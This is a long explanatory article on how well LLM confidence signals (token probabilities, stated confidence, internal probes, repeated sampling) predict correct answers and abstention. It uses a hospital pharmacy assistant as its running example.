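Token probabilities are also less informative when a model reasons before answering, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model writes it. The last few tokens are then almost certain even when the reasoning is wrong. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three sets of mathematics problems. On the hardest set, Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on was right 81% of the time, and its answer tokens had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.19, the same as a score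 that is always 1. This was also true on the two easier sets, so the score could not have helped anyone find the wrong answers.

Averaging over the reasoning as well as the answer gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than averaging over the answer alone in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. For Llama-3.1-8B, the running average tended to rise when the final answer was right and fall when it was wrong. The differences at any one token were small, but they accumulated over the response.

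Part of that improvement may be coincidental. On one easy set, Llama-3.1-8B got 82% of the problems right, and the full-text average had an ECE of 0.05. On the hard set, the model's accuracy was 35% and the ECE was 0.46, which implies an average score of around 0.81. The score hardly fell while accuracy dropped by 47 points. It looked well calibrated on the easy problems largely because the average token probability happened to be close to the model's accuracy there.

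A developer can also turn the question of correctness into a single token. The model reads its own answer and then has to write "True" or "False", and the developer compares the probabilities of those two words:

$$p(\text{True})=\frac{q_{\text{True}}}{q_{\text{True}}+q_{\text{False}}}$$

If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. This removes the problem of synonyms, because the answer's wording no longer enters the formula directly. On the hard problems, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.33 with this score, compared with 0.62 with the geometric mean of the answer tokens' probabilities. The ECE of a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed at 0.63. Appending the true-or-false question to the original response, instead of sending everything again, gave similar calibration and cut the extra text to process by 88%.

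### What post-training changes

A model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This training rewards probabilities that match how often each token comes next. Even a perfect match would not show how likely a statement is to be true, because the most frequent way to finish a sentence can be a misconception.

Developers then train the model to follow instructions and to produce responses that people or automated graders prefer. This post-training makes the preferred responses more probable, so the model's token probabilities may no longer match frequencies in text. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before post-training and noticeably less so afterwards.

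Post-training seems to inflate verbal confidence too. In Miao and Ungar's (2026) *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was between 19% and 52% before instruction training, depending on the test, and 88% afterwards. The experiments were not designed to make this comparison, and the prompts and questions may have differed, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

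### Which providers return token probabilities

Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) promoted them to developers as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. A year later, a reply to J_Kvt on Google's forum confirmed that Google had intentionally removed them from the Gemini 3 series.

The change came with little warning. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests that had worked until that day now returned an error. Another wrote that logprobs had stopped working on Gemini 2.5 too, although the user J_Kvt later found that they still worked on 2.5 Flash.

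OpenAI still lets users read token probabilities for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only when reasoning is switched off. The pharmacists would have to choose between a model that reasons about a difficult combination of drugs and one whose probabilities they can read.

| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
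| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No |
| Gemini 3 series | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, by a user's report |
| Open-weight models on the developer's own computers | Yes |

A developer may not notice that the probabilities are missing, because Anthropic's compatible interface usually reports no error when it ignores a request.

In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested several GPT-5 models with reasoning off. They could get the probability of the token the model chose, but on GPT-5.2 and some later models, requests for two or more alternatives caused server errors. A true-or-false score would fail on these models because it needs the probabilities of both words.

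Running an open-weight model avoids this dependence on the provider. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, ran theirs with vLLM, a free program that returns the probability of every token. A hospital that did the same could read these probabilities for as long as it kept the model, but it would need its own computers and might have to accept a weaker assistant.

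### The same answers after different prompts

Suppose the supplier can get both signals. Whether token probability beats verbal confidence turns out to depend heavily on how the developer reads it.

Kim and Kang tested five open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. They used four question sets, covering trivia, science, common misconceptions, and school and general knowledge. This gave 20 combinations of model and question set, each with 734 to 1,155 questions.

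The researchers asked each model for a short answer and the probability that it was right, which served as the model's verbal confidence. They marked the answer right or wrong by comparing it with the accepted ones. They then kept the answer, verbal confidence and mark fixed while placing the answer after different pieces of text. For each text, they computed a token score, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens.

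| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question followed by "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess, with "Answer:" opening the reply | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| Original prompt asking for a guess and its probability, with "Guess:" opening the reply | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Verbal confidence stayed the same, with an AUROC of 0.702. It ranked answers better than a token score read after the plain question, but worse than one read after the original prompt, which had produced the answer. The token score ranked answers better after the original prompt in all 20 combinations. In 13 of them, changing the prompt also changed whether the token score or verbal confidence was better, and in eight of those the margins were too large to attribute to chance.

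Because AUROC depends only on ranking, the different prompts must have altered which answers ranked above which.

The token score's average ECE was almost the same after the plain question (0.309) as after the original prompt (0.308), but the scores were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the plain question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt. ECE alone would not have shown this difference in direction. Verbal confidence had an average ECE of 0.433, so a comparison based only on average ECE would have favoured token probability in both cases.

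#### Which part of the prompt mattered

Kim and Kang started with the plain question and added the original prompt's other features one at a time. With only the question, and "Answer:" opening the reply, AUROC was 0.549. Replacing "Answer:" with "Guess:" raised it to 0.611, and telling the model to give only a short guess raised it to 0.719. Adding the rest of the answer format raised it to 0.759, and adding the request for a probability left it almost unchanged at 0.757. The size of each change depends on the order, but the instruction to answer briefly produced the largest gain in both orders they tried.

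A likely explanation is that chat models normally reply in full sentences. After a plain question, a bare name is an improbable reply whether it is right or wrong, so its score mostly reflects the unexpected format. When the prompt specifies a short answer, format matters less and the probabilities can reflect how strongly the model favours one answer over another.

Consistent with this explanation, when the models saw lettered options and answered with a letter, the choice of prompt changed AUROC by only 0.043 on average and never changed which signal was better. AUROC barely moved for four of the five models but still shifted considerably for Qwen3.5-9B. If the pharmacy assistant has to choose between "safe", "monitor" and "avoid", its token probabilities should be easier to interpret than those of a free-form reply.

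The choice of prompt affected the AUROC gap between the two signals more than the choice of formula did. Switching between the geometric mean and the first-token score changed the gap by 0.070 after the plain question and by 0.026 after the original prompt, while switching between those two prompts changed it by 0.189.

The marking method could also affect the comparison. Requiring an exact match with an accepted answer lowered accuracy by about 11 points. After the plain question, when the token score was already low and verbal confidence was too high, this moved the ECE comparison by 0.181 in favour of the token score. After the original prompt, when both scores were too high, it moved the comparison by only 0.005.

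#### Why earlier comparisons disagreed

*Just Ask for Calibration* favoured verbal confidence, while Ni and colleagues (2024), whom Kim and Kang also cite, favoured token probability on less common questions. The two studies used different models and questions, and they also measured different things. Ni and colleagues read token probabilities after a prompt that asked the model how certain it was. *Just Ask for Calibration* could not obtain token probabilities from the closed models, so it estimated them from how often an answer appeared in ten samples.

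Kim and Kang reviewed 12 earlier studies containing 15 such comparisons. For 11 of the 15, the original researchers reported what text the model had been given when they measured its probability. Six of those comparisons used a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and five used one that did. The researchers reported how they combined the token probabilities for only seven comparisons.

Since changing the prompt can reverse the result on identical answers, some of the disagreement could come from the choice of prompt. Kim and Kang did not rerun the earlier experiments, so we cannot tell from the review how much. Sorting prompts by whether they ask for confidence also overlooks whether they ask for a short answer, which mattered more in Kim and Kang's own results. Future studies would need to publish their full prompts to be compared properly.

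#### How far the result extends

The original prompt has an advantage because the model chose its answer there, but this explains only a small part of the gap. The software always took the most probable next token, so those tokens were bound to score well. Kim and Kang checked for this advantage with a second set of answers, which the models gave when told only to answer briefly. AUROC for these answers was 0.775 after the prompt that produced them, 0.730 after the prompt asking for a guess and a probability, and 0.573 after the plain question.

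A supplier can score the assistant's own answers by reading the probabilities as the assistant writes them. If the supplier later uses the assistant to check an answer from another source, it should expect a lower score and set a new threshold. Corrections don't carry over between prompts either. Applying one fitted after a different prompt raised the Brier score by 0.05 to 0.15.

The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, including one with 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in versions of the five original models that had no instruction training, where AUROC rose in only nine of 20 combinations. Many of those models' replies did not follow the requested format, so the comparison covers an uneven selection of questions.

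The study didn't test closed models, long answers, conversations or reasoning before the answer, and a modern pharmacy assistant is likely to involve all four. The study's results are strong evidence that the prompt can determine which signal looks better, but they don't establish that token probability would rank a leading model's answers better than its verbal confidence does.

Verbal confidence also depended on how an answer was worded. Kim and Kang inserted their own answers into the reply and had the models state only a probability. On trivia questions, the models gave the standard name for a correct answer 11 points more confidence than another correct name. Across all the questions, they gave a correct answer only six points more than a plausible wrong one. When the correct trivia answers appeared under their alternative names, the models gave slightly more confidence to the wrong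 answers. A pharmacist who types in a drug's less common name might therefore get a lower number for the same advice.

### Accuracy information inside the model

Before a model produces either signal, each of its layers computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. Researchers with access to these numbers can look for information about accuracy that the model's stated confidence leaves out.

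The usual tool is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{estimate}=w_1h_1+w_2h_2+\cdots+w_dh_d+b$$

Here the *h*'s are the activations, and researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* to match known outcomes. Miao and Ungar asked small open-weight models each question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then fitted a probe to predict this share from the activations. In these runs, they prompted the models only for an answer, without mentioning confidence.

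In Qwen2.5-7B, before instruction training, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy when the researchers grouped questions by how often the model got them right. They took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer, so the probe estimated how likely this model was to get the question right. That would help the pharmacy pass hard questions to a person, but it could not catch a mistake made during the answer.

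A separate probe predicted the confidence that the model would state. Its weights were almost unrelated to those of the accuracy probe, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Miao and Ungar conclude that information about accuracy is present in the model but does not reach the confidence it states.

That conclusion is plausible, but the similarity figure alone is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always have a cosine close to zero, and two probes with a cosine that low can still give estimates that rise and fall together if the activations are correlated. The accuracy probe also had an advantage over the model's stated confidence, because the researchers fitted it to questions with known answers.

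Changing the model's activations gives more direct evidence about its stated confidence. Miao and Ungar averaged the difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence responses to the same questions, then added or subtracted multiples of it while the model stated its confidence. On mathematics problems, this moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence from its usual 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. The questions were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the change.

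Miao and Ungar also compared two ways of asking Qwen2.5-7B for its confidence. When the model only rated its chance of answering correctly, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were partly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply, they were largely opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. This gives suppliers a reason to test asking for confidence separately, although the model is much smaller than current assistants. Kumaran and colleagues (2026), whom Miao and Ungar cite, found that verbal confidence was stored next to the answer.

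Miao and Ungar then used one pass to estimate accuracy from the activations and a second to adjust the stated confidence towards that estimate. Calibration improved by a factor of four to seven. A supplier with access to the estimate could also show it to pharmacists without altering what the model says.

Mammen and colleagues compared internal activity with token probabilities in small coding agents, which wrote commands, database queries and Python programs in up to ten steps. They averaged the activations where the agent chose an action, reduced them to 64 numbers and fitted a model to predict whether the task would succeed. A second method tracked how the activations changed from step to step.

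One of these internal methods had the best AUROC in each of the nine combinations of model and task. For the largest model on database queries, the best internal method scored 0.84, compared with 0.62 for a calibrated average of token probabilities. A method that used the pattern of token probabilities across the steps scored 0.74, so some of the information that the average missed was available without looking inside the model.

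The token average could also be almost perfectly calibrated and still rank tasks hardly better than chance. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Python tasks, it had an ECE of 0.002 and an AUROC of 0.52.

Mammen and colleagues did not test verbal confidence, and they fitted and tested their predictors on the same kinds of task. A hospital would have to test whether a probe fitted to common drug combinations also worked on rare ones. It would also need an open-weight model, or a provider willing to run the probe, because providers of closed models don't give customers access to the activations.

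## Checking whether the model acts on the confidence it states

A supplier that can't read a model's activations or token probabilities can still observe what the model does. If verbal confidence is the model's estimate of being right, it should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The model should also decline to answer, or *abstain*, when its confidence is low, and do so more often when a mistake would cause more harm. If the pharmacy assistant says it is 60% sure that two drugs are safe together and recommends them anyway, either the 60% means little or the assistant isn't using it.

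### How sure a model should be before it answers

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, built a test called RiskEval around a simple scoring rule. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer has a probability *c* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$c\times 1-(1-c)\times\lambda=c(1+\lambda)-\lambda$$

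Answering is worthwhile when this is at least zero, the score for abstaining. Rearranging gives the threshold:

$$c\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

When an error costs as much as a right answer earns (λ = 1), the model should answer if it is at least 50% likely to be right. When an error costs ten times as much (λ = 10), the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. At λ = 100 it is 99%. (Similar arithmetic, with different costs, can tell a user when to check an answer.)

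The 200 scored answers from the hospital show how the rule works.

| Policy | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every question | 170 − 30 = 140 | 170 − 300 = −130 |
| Answer only when "95% sure" | 135 − 15 = 120 | 135 − 150 = −15 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 1, both of the assistant's confidence levels are above the 50% threshold, so it should answer everything. At λ = 10, the threshold rises to 91%, so the rule allows only the "95% sure" answers. This is much better than answering everything, but it still loses 15 points because those answers are right only 90% of the time. The assistant is overconfident by just five points, which is enough to make it answer when it should abstain.

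### What happened when errors cost more

Wang and colleagues gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). In the prompt, they explained the scoring, with penalties from 0.1 to 100, and asked for an answer and a confidence level. They did not state the threshold, so the models had to work it out.

The models' abstention rate barely changed as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, they kept answering almost every question even when the penalty was 100 points. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. In a second version of the prompt, the researchers told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if it was too low, but this made almost no difference.

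The researchers then applied the rule themselves, keeping an answer if the model's stated confidence reached the threshold and otherwise counting it as an abstention. The table shows results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are divided by 1 + λ so that the largest penalties don't dominate the average.

| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Score from the model's own decisions | Score with the rule imposed |
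|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.670 | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.506 | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 0.761 | 0.474 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.935 | 0.816 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemma 3n | 0.875 | 0.846 | −0.862 | −0.295 |

Imposing the rule raised every model's score by 0.31 to 0.69. But all ten still scored below zero, the score a model would get by abstaining every time. Much of the gain may therefore have come from answering fewer questions rather than choosing the right ones.

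Wang and colleagues conclude that models often estimate their uncertainty well but fail to act on it. Results on Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence for the first part. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, so every model's stated confidence was badly wrong. Qwen3-Next Thinking's main problem was overconfidence. Its average confidence of 94% was above the 91% threshold for answering at λ = 10, so at that penalty its stated confidence often gave it no reason to abstain.

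GPQA Diamond gives better evidence. At the same high penalties, GPT-5 mini had an ECE of only 0.09. Its average confidence of 86% was below the lowest threshold, so it should have abstained on most questions, but only 16% of its decisions agreed with the rule. GPT-5 mini therefore stated a fairly accurate level of doubt and then answered anyway. Imposing the rule raised its score from −0.181 to 0.007, but this was barely better than always abstaining, and no model scored higher.

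### Retests on other models

The models in RiskEval had to convert a penalty into a threshold, which may have been part of the difficulty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) removed that step in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by offering credit for abstaining. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, which is the same threshold that a penalty of 3 sets.

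The study tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. All four abstained more as the credit for abstaining rose, but not enough. At credits equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A small check that stated penalties instead of credit gave similar results, so the use of credit probably doesn't explain why abstention rose here but stayed flat in RiskEval. The difference may come from the questions or from the models, since RiskEval mostly used smaller ones.

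A model can also abstain more without responding to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters. With a 75% threshold stated directly in the prompt, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%.

With the added line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The rate was already so high that it had little room to rise, but it also changed little, by at most 3.4 points, in four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions. Without the line, the 12 versions abstained 5.5 points *less* at the higher threshold.

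Moon also gave the models the missing estimate. Each prompt contained the model's own answer, the probability that it was right and the threshold, and the model had to decide whether to give the answer. The 12 versions still barely responded to the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond when given both numbers, but on ordinary questions, where they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold increased abstention by only about three points.

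If a hospital's AI supplier adds "say you don't know if you are unsure" to the prompt and the assistant starts declining more questions, the hospital can't conclude that the assistant is weighing the risk of a mistake. To find out, the supplier would have to vary the stated risk and see whether the number of questions the assistant declines changes with it.

More recent models differ in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63%. The researchers then replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so that abstaining was the only good response. Abstention rose by only five percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically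 clear for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. A high abstention rate in a current model therefore mostly reflects a general tendency to decline. The experiment didn't vary the penalty for a wrong answer, so it doesn't show whether these models would respond to one.

### Committing to an answer or withholding it

RiskEval tests whether a model abstains when it should. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tests whether a model's verbal confidence better predicts that its answer is right or that it will later stand by that answer.

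The experiment has two phases. In the first, the model answers a question and then, in a separate request, rates its confidence in that answer. It isn't told that another decision is coming. In the second phase, the model gets the question and its answer again and chooses either to commit, which means showing the answer to a user, or to abstain. The prompt for this choice warns that some questions have no correct option and that it is "better to be safe than sorry".

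Kumaran tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B without reasoning, each on the same two sets of multiple-choice questions. The models stated their confidence on a scale of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and separately as a number from 0 to 100. Kumaran also recorded the token probability of the chosen option and calibrated it on other questions.

For each signal, the study computed one AUROC for correctness and another for commitment. The commitment AUROC measures how well the signal ranks answers the model later commits to above those it withholds. The gap is the commitment AUROC minus the correctness AUROC.

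| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 |
| Verbal confidence, ten labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Verbal confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 |

Token probability predicted correctness and commitment about equally well, with a median gap of 0.02. Verbal confidence on the labelled scale predicted correctness poorly and commitment better, with a median gap of 0.13. If the assistant tells a pharmacist it is "almost certain", that may be a better sign that it would stick to its answer than that the answer is right.

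The pattern also appeared in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. The gap for verbal confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16. But token probability lost its advantage in these models, and verbal confidence ranked right answers better in four of the seven combinations where both signals were available. This study therefore gives a supplier whose assistant reasons before answering no reason to prefer token probability.

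### Could abstention just be a threshold on confidence?

A gap of this kind doesn't prove that verbal confidence measures anything other than correctness. Suppose the pharmacy assistant commits to every "95% sure" answer and withholds every "75% sure" one. Its confidence then predicts commitment perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, while its AUROC for correctness is still 0.65. The gap is 0.35 even if the stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness, because any imperfect estimate predicts a decision based on it better than it predicts the truth.

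To test this explanation, Kumaran fits a straight line that predicts verbal confidence from token probability, then subtracts the prediction from the stated confidence. This removes the part of verbal confidence that token probability can account for. If the line predicts 80% for an answer and the model's stated confidence is 90%, the remainder, or *residual*, is 10 points. If the residual contains further evidence about correctness, answers with higher residuals should be right more often.

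When Kumaran removed token probability from verbal confidence on the labelled scale, the residual predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49), but it still predicted commitment in all eight combinations (median 0.64). When Kumaran instead removed verbal confidence from token probability, the residual predicted both correctness (0.69) and commitment (0.63).

Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence contains a separate component related to commitment. Kumaran argues that if verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual would be noise and would predict neither commitment nor correctness. That holds only if the noise affects the stated number but not the decision. If the decision depends on the same noisy estimate, an answer whose estimate happens to be too high will get both a higher stated confidence and a better chance of being committed to.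 The residual would then predict commitment but not correctness, which is what Kumaran found. So the analysis doesn't rule out that the model simply commits to an answer when its noisy estimate of correctness passes a threshold.

It does rule out the more hopeful possibility that the extra information in verbal confidence helps identify right answers. Someone deciding which answers to check has little need to know whether that extra information is noise or reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer.

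Experiments on Gemma 4's activations support a link between verbal confidence and the later decision to commit or abstain. A linear probe on the activations immediately after the model's answer could predict this decision with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had seen the request to make it. A similar probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. Kumaran also changed the activations along a direction related to verbal confidence but not to token probability. Pushing them towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. This is good evidence that an internal signal underlying verbal confidence affects the model's decisions, although Kumaran tested this intervention on only one model.

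### How the two findings fit together

RiskEval found that models don't act on their stated confidence, while Kumaran found that stated confidence predicts whether they withhold an answer. Both can be true if confidence determines which answers a model withholds, but the threshold for withholding them doesn't depend much on the penalty for an error. Kumaran kept the instructions the same within each test, so a model with a fixed threshold would still be more likely to withhold low-confidence answers. RiskEval changed the penalty, which should have moved the threshold, but the threshold stayed about the same.

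An earlier study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), separates the two parts more directly. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions when given the option. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its calibrated token probability was about 77%, though nobody had told it to use that threshold. When the researchers strengthened or weakened the internal confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B, its abstention rate ranged from 7% to 67%.

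When GPT-4o was then told which threshold to use, it abstained more as the threshold rose, so its own threshold wasn't completely fixed. But it was far too cautious. At a stated threshold of only 46%, it abstained about half the time when it had 80% confidence in an answer. This is the opposite of the error in RiskEval, where models answered too often.

Wording may explain some of that difference. The prompt in Kumaran's two-phase experiment urged caution, and when Kumaran removed that warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on one question set fell from 72% to 35%. A warning can thus change the threshold for answering substantially, even though a numerical penalty may hardly move it. Without the warning, verbal confidence still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

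This reconciliation is an inference, because the studies used different models and questions, and none measured commitment while varying the penalty. It also does not apply equally to every model. Wu and colleagues (2025), whom Moon cites, found that leading models refused more questions as penalties grew, though less consistently than the scoring rule required.

If it is right, the pharmacy assistant might withhold the answers it is least confident in but use the same confidence threshold for a mild antacid as for a blood thinner. Telling the assistant that mistakes with blood thinners can be fatal might make it more cautious, but the supplier couldn't rely on it to be cautious enough without being too cautious.

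The alternative is to apply the threshold in software, outside the model. Moon tried this with the true-or-false score, after correcting it using questions with known answers. The software gave an answer only when the corrected score exceeded the threshold. It let through 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, so raising the threshold now reduced the number of questions answered, as intended.

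This scored clearly better than the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 50%, but the difference at 75% was too small to be sure of. The correction also had to be fitted on similar questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the software let through too many wrong answers at the 75% threshold and scored worse than if it had abstained on every question.

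## Measuring behavioural reliability with repeated runs and scored cases

Any threshold for using an answer depends on how often similar answers are right. A hospital can gather evidence about this in two ways. It can ask the assistant the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, which needs no expert and works on new questions. Or its pharmacists can score a sample of real answers. This takes far more skilled time, but it can also catch mistakes the assistant makes every time.

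### Asking the same question ten times

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Suppose the supplier asks the pharmacy assistant the same question about two drugs ten times. Seven answers advise avoiding the combination, two recommend monitoring the patient and one calls the combination safe. Agreement on "avoid" is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7.

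Counting is this simple only if the assistant must choose from a fixed list. In free text, all ten answers may use different words, and a program that compares the exact text would find no agreement at all. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured disagreement between meanings instead:

1. The model answers the question several times (ten in most of their tests).
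2. A program sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question, and a second language model makes that judgement.
3. The program takes the share *p* of the answers in each group *c* and computes the *semantic entropy*, which rises as the answers spread over more meanings.

$$\text{SE}=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c$$

For the ten answers above, this gives

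$$-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.80$$

The score is 0 when all ten answers mean the same thing and ln 10 (about 2.30) when each means something different. If every wording counted as a separate answer, these ten would score 2.30, even though they contain only three different recommendations.

If the provider returns token probabilities, the program can add up the probabilities of the answers in each group instead of counting the answers. The earlier example combined "Avoid this combination" and "Avoid this pairing" in this way. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting worked about as well, so a supplier can use the method with a model that returns no token probabilities.

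Averaged over 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.70 for a true-or-false score. The models tested are now obsolete. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes named the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, G12D, and either answer looks equally convincing on its own.

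The program can group answers incorrectly. In one test, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, which made a stable answer look uncertain. A pharmacy supplier would have to decide whether "reduce the dose" and "halve the dose" are the same advice.

Testing a long answer requires splitting it into separate claims, because a model's uncertainty can differ from one claim to the next. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. An answer that names a drug interaction, explains it and recommends a dose would also need to be tested claim by claim.

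Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them takes more. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers that all differ need 45 comparisons, while ten that all match need nine if the program compares each new answer with one member of each group. The paper's estimator needed 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance. A program can also stop generating answers once they clearly agree. Ding (2026) simulated such a rule in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, and it used about 20 samples per question instead of 50 without making the majority answer wrong more often.

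### Answers that are wrong every time

Farquhar and colleagues warn that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because its training text contained a common misconception. This can be a large share of the errors. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a very small model. All ten were right on 48% of the questions and all ten were wrong on 36.5%. The ten wrong answers to a question need not have been identical, but no vote among them could have produced the right one. (Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency", which looks like a triumph for agreement. It isn't, because that score counts how many samples matched the answer key, and nobody has a key for a live question.)

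Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked at errors where 15 further samples all meant the same as the model's first, wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors where the answers varied. The low figure follows almost directly from selecting errors with no disagreement to detect. The decline in other signals is more worrying. The true-or-false score, for example, fell from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75.

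Tan and colleagues also compared Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller ones did, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. If the same holds for current models, repeated runs will catch a smaller share of errors as models get larger.

Ding's audit suggests that the problem persisted in somewhat newer models. In a graduate course, 53 people each drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, using four-option science questions from GPQA Diamond. Ding later ran a smaller check on Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 questions.

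| Model | Majority answer right | Majority answer wrong when at least 80% of samples agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 36% |

In the table, the larger model in each family repeated its answers more often than the smaller one but was no more accurate. GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement across runs on 77% of the questions, and nearly half of those answers were wrong. One weakness of the course runs is that nobody logged which version of each model they used. Ding repeated the GPT comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and again found that the larger model was more consistent but equally accurate. The answer key also appears to be ambiguous or wrong for some questions, which would inflate the error rates.

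Some of the agreement between runs depended on the order of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. A supplier whose assistant picks from a list should shuffle the list between runs.

Asking a second model helps more with consistent errors, because it will often disagree with the first one's mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. In Ding's check, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions they both got wrong. Ding's rate is higher partly because it excludes questions that only one model got wrong, and each question had just three wrong options. Still, when two models agree, the pharmacist has less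 reassurance than two independent opinions would give.

### Rewording the question

Repeating a question varies only the random choices made while the model writes, so testing whether the answer depends on the phrasing requires rewording the question. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) gave two small models up to 30 rewordings of each factual question, with several instructions and sampling settings. With ten rewordings, the models correctly answered 62% of the questions they had first got wrong under at least one condition, and never correctly answered the other 38%. Using more than about ten rewordings changed these categories little.

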